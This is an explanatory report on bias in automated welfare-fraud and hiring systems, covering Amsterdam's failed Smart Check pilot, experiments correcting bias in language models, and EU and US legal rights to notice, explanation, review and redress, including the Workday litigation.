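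The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and sought advice from academics, the consulting firm Deloitte and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates.

The training data were weaker. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, explains that the model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Each case was labelled according to whether it had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worthy, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the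 people they screened.

The city defined fairness as an equal false positive share across groups, meaning the percentage of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged. The table compares this with other measures for the first version of the model.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
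| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. This measure understates the problem for applicants who did not need investigating, among whom the non-Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. Also by the city's measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. These early results came from applications that staff re-examined without consequences for the applicants.

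The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, as they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, but the model was more biased overall.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. It did the reverse for the other cases. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

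But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in positive predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the existing gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. It calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which goes too far, because a more accurate score can narrow several gaps at once.

The live pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation, although an employee first checked whether the flag made sense. Bias returned, but in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right cases. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would fit a model trained on data where most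 cases deserved investigation. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it published its data and methods, while the project page gives no figures. On bias, the city's conclusion is reasonable, because a pilot of that size can't reliably distinguish a reversed bias from none. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. The 95% range would run from women being 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to about 60%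 more likely.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register now lists the tool as out of use, but still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases.

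### What people concluded from it

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. That was reasonable if the main faults were fixable ones, a bad cut-off and too little data. But more testing would have subjected more real applicants to unnecessary investigations.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was wrong from the start. He warned before the pilot that equalising results by nationality would not protect smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a government should judge people by what others did in the past. In March 2022, the welfare recipients' council had called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier advice had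 led the city to drop age and some other inputs, but the city still went ahead with the pilot.

Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, thought the many protocols had obscured questions the city had never settled, such as when profiling is justified. She also thought elected members had heard about the project far too late to decide those questions.

The pilot's results support a narrower conclusion than any of these, which is that passing a bias test before launch is weak evidence that a model will be fair afterwards. Reweighting equalised one measure for one characteristic on old data, but the result did not hold for new applicants. One failed pilot does not show that every such model must fail.

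### Corrections for language models

An employer or agency that uses a language model can remove names from applications, tell the model not to discriminate, train it further or edit its internal activity.

Removing names is the easiest option, and it helps when the name or a stated characteristic is the main cue. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that stating a candidate's race or sex was the main cause of the gaps in their small models. But other details can reveal the same information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Dialect and word choice can have similar effects.

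Karvonen and Marks confirmed earlier findings that instructions against discrimination work well in simple tests. They tried four instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the prompt contained only a résumé and a basic task, gaps between Black and white candidates stayed below about two percentage points. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Under the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 6 and 9 points.

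Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the instructions limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had changed the decision, and it never mentioned race or sex. Gerszberg and colleagues had also found, with older models, that neither a fairness instruction nor a request for reasons reliably reduced gender gaps. Asking for reasons mainly made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

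Developers can also train a model on pairs of applications that differ only in a name, rewarding it for giving both the same answer. The evidence that this works is indirect. The dialect penalty in recent models suggests that training corrects bias triggered by the cues it covers, such as names, but not by other cues. Karvonen and Marks think targeted training might reduce some of the gaps they found, but they did not test it.

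They tested a direct edit instead. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about Black people and texts about white people, and used the scaled difference as a "race direction", u. They did the same for sex. The edit replaces v with

v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the text lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 2 and 6, the edit moves every résumé to 4 and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged.

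In four open models, the edit cut every gap to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college test, although the directions came from simple invented texts unrelated to colleges. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points (Mistral Small) to 3.7 points (the smaller Gemma 3). An agency that rents a closed model can't make this edit because it has no access to the model's internal activity. The experiment covered only two races and two sexes, and left out the detailed job descriptions that real screening uses.

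Later results are mixed and come from different tasks, so none is a direct replication. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) used a related edit to narrow gaps between men and women when a model predicted people's professions from their biographies. But *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) found that removing the gender direction from a recommendation model made its recommendations for men and women differ more, even though it lowered the model's internal sensitivity to gender.

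*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) helps explain why such edits are hard to predict. A model approved 32 of 100 applications with white-associated names and 31 of 100 otherwise identical ones with Black-associated names, so its decisions looked fair. Pushing its internal activity in the middle layers towards the pattern for Black names turned nearly all 32 approvals into rejections. The same push in the late layers did little, even though the patterns for the two groups differed strongly there. A model can therefore hold a lot of information about race that doesn't affect its decisions, and an edit may change that information without making the decisions fairer.

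### Reversing a gap instead of closing it

A correction based on old data can be too large for new data. Suppose an agency finds that its score wrongly flags non-citizens 6 percentage points more often than citizens, and lowers non-citizens' scores enough to close that gap. If the gap among this year's applicants would have been only 2 points without the correction, the score now wrongly flags citizens 4 points more often than non-citizens. Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam, where the people in the pilot differed from those in the training data.

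Language models can overcorrect too. All the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found in realistic settings favoured Black and female candidates. They suspected that the instructions were interacting with phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the gaps remained when they deleted those phrases. When Gerszberg and colleagues gave a version of Llama 2 one of the prompts they hoped would reduce bias, it was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

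Moving everyone to a midpoint should carry less risk of overcorrection than giving one group a bonus, because the size of the correction doesn't depend on an old estimate of the gap. The recommendation experiment shows that this still can't be assumed. After any correction, the agency needs to measure the gap again on new cases and count a disadvantage for the group that used to benefit as a failure. A white or male applicant who loses an interview because of an overcorrection has the same claim to equal treatment as anyone else.

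### The limits on using group data

An agency can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which group. The EU's GDPR makes some of that information hard to use because it gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and a few other matters. Sex, age and nationality don't have this special protection, so an agency can compare groups by those more easily than by ethnicity or disability. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

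The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception that also covers organisations using high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. The regulation's stated reason is that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in tools outside the high-risk category.

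The new *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The organisation must secure the data, limit their reuse, control access, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported in January 2026 that European data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the strict necessity test.

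Amsterdam's experience illustrates problems with two of these conditions. Before the pilot, the city thought it had corrected the bias. Under such a rule, an agency in that position might delete its data and then be unable to detect the bias if it returned. The ban on sharing also makes outside audits harder. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a possible solution, in which journalists wrote the tests and the city ran them on its own records and shared only the totals. But outsiders still have to trust the city to run the tests honestly, and Amsterdam couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

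Article 4a permits the use of the data, but the part covering other systems and users of high-risk systems expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the high-risk rules now apply only from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services. Permission also doesn't help when the data was never collected, as with the missing answers to the DWP's equality questions.

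Acting on a gap raises a separate legal problem, because using a different cut-off for each race is disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to reduce disparate impact. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results, without strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Courts have been more flexible in other areas. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a criminal risk tool to treat men and women differently because this made the tool more accurate.

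Changing the target, or choosing the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models, is legally safer. The agency uses group data to compare models and then applies the same rule to everyone. The legal status of reweighting is less clear, because group membership shapes the model even though the finished score doesn't use it as an input.

### When to do without a model

Some scores aren't worth repairing. An agency without reliable records of what it wants to predict can't train a good model or check whether a correction worked. A model is also of little use if it barely improves on the existing process, as Lighthouse Reports found in Amsterdam, or if most of its flags are false and a false flag does serious harm. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, has said the city will not use AI to assess welfare applications again.

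Loek Berkers, one of the model's data scientists, objects that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. These are good reasons to compare a model with the process it would replace, but weaker reasons to use this model, which had no clear advantage over the caseworkers in the pilot.

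Besides using a model or relying on caseworkers' suspicion, an agency can check a random sample of claims. This gives every group the same chance of a check and produces the unbiased data that a later model would need, but it will find fewer errors per check, and some honest people will still be checked. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, where a mistaken flag might only lead to an unnecessary letter. Caseworkers' bias needs correcting whether or not a model replaces them. Amsterdam promised a report on this bias, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

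## Rights to notice, explanation, human review and appeal

Ines Duarte doesn't know that the agency used a score to select her, because its letter mentioned only a routine review. Depending on where she lives, she may be able to demand reasons, a human decision, an appeal and compensation, but she first has to find out that an automated system was involved.

### Being told

Many people never find out that AI was used to assess them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys showing that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. Yet there has been little litigation over these tools, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use them.

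The EU's GDPR requires organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. They must do this around the time they obtain the data, and people can ask for the same information later. Duarte needs to be told at the time her payments stop, when a paragraph in the privacy notice she received with her application form months earlier would be of little use.

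Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act is broader. It requires organisations to inform people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records that the 2026 amendments gave organisations a grace period for this duty.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a ban, so an organisation must comply even if nobody complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions,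 the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The CJEU expects the same safeguards in any law that authorises such decisions.

An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that its software only produces a score and that somebody else decides. The CJEU considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to OQ, a German woman, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the inputs and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

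If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it would not have to explain how it had calculated OQ's score. The lender had made a decision but generally wouldn't know how the score worked, so OQ would have had nobody to ask. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

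The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly". If a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores and 5 of 100 with high ones, the score clearly plays a determining role. If it refuses 60 and 45, the score's role is much less clear. Only the bank has these figures, so an applicant would need a regulator or court to obtain them.

Duarte's case would differ from OQ's because her agency calculates its own score. If an official signs every order to stop payments, the agency will say that a human decided. The court's reasoning suggests looking at how often officials depart from the score, but *OQ v Land Hessen* concerned two separate organisations and did not settle the question for a single agency that both calculates the score and acts on it.

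The ruling also came slowly. OQ complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. SCHUFA said it had erased the disputed score by then, and the case still had to go back to the German court.

### What the reasons must contain

In February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her meaningful information, but the court enforcing that decision did not know what the company had to provide.

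According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

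An invented version of Duarte's fraud score illustrates this last kind of explanation. The score adds 10 points for each change of address in two years, and 25 points if a person has difficulty walking but their file mentions regular exercise. The agency flags anyone with 40 points or more. Duarte gets 20 points for moving twice and 25 for the mention of exercise, so her score is 45.

| Change to Duarte's file | Score | Flagged? |
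|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | Yes |
| One move instead of two | 35 | No |
| No mention of exercise | 20 | No |

The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have kept her payments if she had moved only once, but this would not help her, because she did move twice. The last row would lead her to the false sentence about daily walks. An explanation that gives only one alternative can therefore leave out the one that matters, and the list of data used is more important for someone whose file contains an error.

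Companies can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

The requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" is harder to meet with a language model. An agency could ask the model why it scored Duarte as it did and send her the answer, but that answer is also generated text and, as in the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, may leave out what changed the decision. A more reliable method would be to remove a fact from the file, run the model again many times and report how often the result changes.

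### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation using a high-risk system must explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right could be more useful to Duarte than the GDPR right because it doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated, so the agency would still have to explain a decision that an official had signed.

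Article 27 of the Act also requires public bodies and some private organisations to carry out a fundamental rights assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must work out whom the system could harm and how, and plan for human oversight and complaints.

Amendments delayed much of this by postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027. National Law Review reports that the original date was 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the new date applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III.

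| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Notice and explanation of solely automated decisions, and limits on making them | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Telling people about the use of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Fundamental rights assessment before use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role in a decision | Originally 2 August 2026; now uncertain |

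It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The article is outside the Act's three delayed sections, which suggests that its date has not moved. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines those systems is in one of the delayed sections. An organisation could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

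### Having a person decide

A right to human review gives people little protection if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the software. In the hospital programme that used predicted spending, doctors had the final say but barely reduced the bias. This is some of the best evidence on human review because the programme involved real patients.

A reviewer also needs information that the software didn't have. Dutch officials received applications with high risk scores but no explanation of the scores, and South Africa's appeals process used the same databases again. Duarte's reviewer has to listen to the recording of her interview or ask her whether she walks every day, because that claim will still be in the summary.

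Article 22 may encourage token review. An organisation that adds a human decision-maker can argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated, and so avoid the article. The organisation saves the most money if that person works quickly and rarely disagrees with the system. The CJEU's approach to scores reduces this incentive only if courts examine what reviewers do.

An agency can measure how much a high-risk mark affects reviewers' decisions by adding marked files that it knows are correct to their normal workload. If reviewers clear 70 of 100 such files but 95 of 100 similar files without the mark, the mark leads them to reject 25 more correct claims in every 100. Hiding the risk score from reviewers, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does for requests for benefit advances, should remove most of that effect. It would not correct reviewers' own biases, such as those Amsterdam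 found in its caseworkers.

### Keeping the money until a hearing

In the United States, a benefit claimant's main protection is due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before taking away something a person is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required the government to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments. The Court made an exception for disability payments in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

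*Mathews* also set out the test that courts still use. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much additional safeguards would reduce it, and what those safeguards would cost the government. A score's error rate bears directly on the risk of error. If most of the people an agency flags are honest, stopping payments because of a flag alone carries a high risk of error, and a phone call beforehand could prevent many mistakes at little cost.

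But due process binds only the government. Gilman points out that private companies now effectively run some fraud detection programmes, so it is unclear whether the constitutional rules apply to them. States may also know little about how their purchased systems work, and the vendors claim trade secrecy, so an official at the hearing may be unable to explain the accusation.

Paying people while their claims are reviewed can be expensive. Gilman cites a federal estimate that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11–15% of the total paid. Organised criminals using stolen identities took much of this money. A rule that kept every suspicious claim in payment for months would have increased those losses. A quick identity check before payment seems a better response to that kind of fraud than stopping payments to a known claimant whose file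 looks odd.

### Getting a decision overturned

Appeals correct only the decisions that people challenge. At the rates alleged in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Even if only one refusal in ten was wrong, appeals would correct about 18 of the 1,000 wrong refusals, or less than 2%.

A low success rate, such as the one the claimants in South Africa report, is just as hard to interpret. To find out whether its refusals were correct or its appeals process was ineffective, an agency would have to investigate a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. It could then report the share of wrong refusals that its appeals process corrects, which is more informative than the share of appeals that succeed.

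### Suing the company that made the software

Someone rejected for a job usually has no internal appeal, so a discrimination lawsuit may be the only way to challenge the result. Derek Mobley's case against Workday is testing whether applicants can sue the software company as well as the employer. Mobley argued that Workday was liable as an employment agency, as the employers' agent, or as an indirect employer.

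A California federal court accepted the agent argument in July 2024, at least as a legal theory. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a company can be liable in its own right if employers delegate their traditional functions to it. Mobley alleged that Workday's software rejected or advanced candidates. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* reports the court's reasoning that an employer should not be able to escape liability by handing hiring to a third party. The court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

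Workday then argued that the federal law against age discrimination doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress had considered an amendment explicitly allowing them and had not passed it. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts had allowed such claims for years. Lin did dismiss a disability claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer, because the complaint didn't allege that the software could detect either condition.

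On 22 June, Lin let an amended version of that claim proceed. It alleged that screening software can infer illness from periods of medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. A test that only swaps names would miss this kind of discrimination.

The June ruling also held that California's employment law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that any liability under that law would be for Workday's own conduct and would not depend on its customers' liability. Lin dismissed two claims that the plaintiffs did not have permission to add, one about Asian American applicants and another that treated Workday as an employer because it screens its own staff with its tools.

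None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates. The company says the claims are false and that its tools consider only qualifications.

### Proving what the software did

The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence than establishing that they can sue. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that they could not have the results of Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose this protection by publicly stating that it tests for bias.

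Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She did order Workday to produce the demographic reports on its own workforce, since it hires with the same tools.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. To qualify, each must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November Workday said there was no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of them. The company has asked Lin to break up the group and to reject proposed classes that it says could include millions of applicants. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not contain it, and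 gave no opinion on causation.

The lack of age data is a serious weakness in the age claim. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is much less persuasive, because most job applications fail anyway. If 2 in 100 normally succeed and a biased tool halves that, an applicant would get 99 rejections instead of 98 and would hardly notice. Detecting the difference requires success rates for large numbers of similar applicants, which the plaintiffs couldn't get from Workday.

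Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few people could afford the expert analysis needed to prove a small statistical effect in a single lawsuit.

Federal agencies are less likely than before to help people challenge biased algorithms. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024 but now wants to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines. Private lawsuits under Title VII can continue without the agency. Benefit claimants are worse off than job applicants because the Justice Department has dropped disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes. Gilman warns that US law generally remedies a biased outcome only if the bias was intentional, and that intent is both less likely and harder to prove when an algorithm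 is involved.

### State and city rules

Some states and cities have added their own rules. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by saying that AI made the decision. Applicants still have to prove discrimination, and the law does not help them get the data they lack.

New York City tries to produce that data before anyone sues. Its Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Penalties have little effect unless the city looks for violations, and Mills cites the state comptroller's December 2025 audit as a reason to doubt the city's enforcement.

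Even a properly conducted audit can quickly go out of date. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's small models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and favoured neither group in 2026. A hiring tool built on these models would need a new audit each time its supplier switched to the next model or an employer changed the model's instructions.

### Being compensated

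Overturning a decision restores the benefit but doesn't compensate the person for harm suffered in the meantime, such as an eviction or a bankruptcy. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial and other damage caused by violations of the regulation. Duarte would have to show that the agency violated it, for example by keeping inaccurate data about her or relying on an unlawful automated decision, and that this caused her loss.

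Compensation after mass errors varies widely. Michigan's settlement works out at less than $500 for each person the state accused of fraud using its system, while victims of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal are entitled to at least €30,000 each. The Dutch government set up a scheme for everyone affected, so parents did not have to prove their losses in court to get the basic amount. Such a scheme seems fairer when one faulty rule has harmed thousands of people.

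### Individual rights or checks before launch

People who want to prevent these harms disagree about whether to rely mainly on individual rights or on checks before a system goes into use.

Checks on the system are needed partly because many people never use their rights. In the earlier invented example, only 990 of the 9,900 honest people whom the agency cut off appealed. Individual explanations also can't reveal a pattern. Duarte could learn exactly how her score was calculated and still not know that the system wrongly flags people with her background twice as often as others. A check before launch could also have stopped Robodebt entirely, because the fault was in the calculation.

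Gilman calls hearings vitally important, though she doubts they can deal with errors on this scale. She also wants agencies to presume that claimants need support instead of presuming fraud.

Defenders of individual rights can reply that no test before launch would have found the false sentence in Duarte's file, because the software had not yet written it, and only she knows what she said. People who had lost care exposed the errors in Arkansas's care software by going to court. Amsterdam's model passed the city's main bias test and then did worse on real applicants. An organisation that tests its own system may also choose a lenient measure, whereas someone who has lost their income has a strong reason to look for the error.

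Much depends on when a right takes effect. Suppose the agency in the example could not cut anyone off until a caseworker had spoken to them, and this saved 80% of the honest people who hadn't replied.

| What the agency does | Honest people still cut off |
|---|---|
| Relies on appeals | 8,910 |
| Halves the false positive rate before launch, then relies on appeals | 4,455 |
| Speaks to people before stopping payments | 1,980 |
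| Halves the false positive rate and speaks to people first | 990 |

Speaking to people before stopping their payments works better here than halving the error rate because nobody has to start an appeal. It would also mean longer payments to the 6,400 fraudulent claimants who hadn't replied. At €1,000 a month each, a month's delay would cost up to €6.4 million, while stopping payments at once would wrongly withhold €9.9 million from honest people. With a more accurate score or slower caseworkers, the first figure could exceed the second.

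The Workday case has made the two approaches harder to combine. Workday's bias tests stayed secret partly because their purpose was legal advice, not business use, and the company had not submitted them to a regulator. Maatman and colleagues therefore advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of such testing. A company that openly used its results to improve its product, or gave them to a regulator, might have to hand them to people suing it. A law that requires tests before launch therefore needs to specify who can see the results.

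Successful appeals should also lead to checks of other cases. If Duarte proves that the software invented a sentence in her interview summary, the agency has reason to compare other summaries with their recordings and restore payments to people affected by the same fault, even if they have not appealed. Until the government stopped using the Robodebt method, successful appeals against it did not help people who had not appealed.
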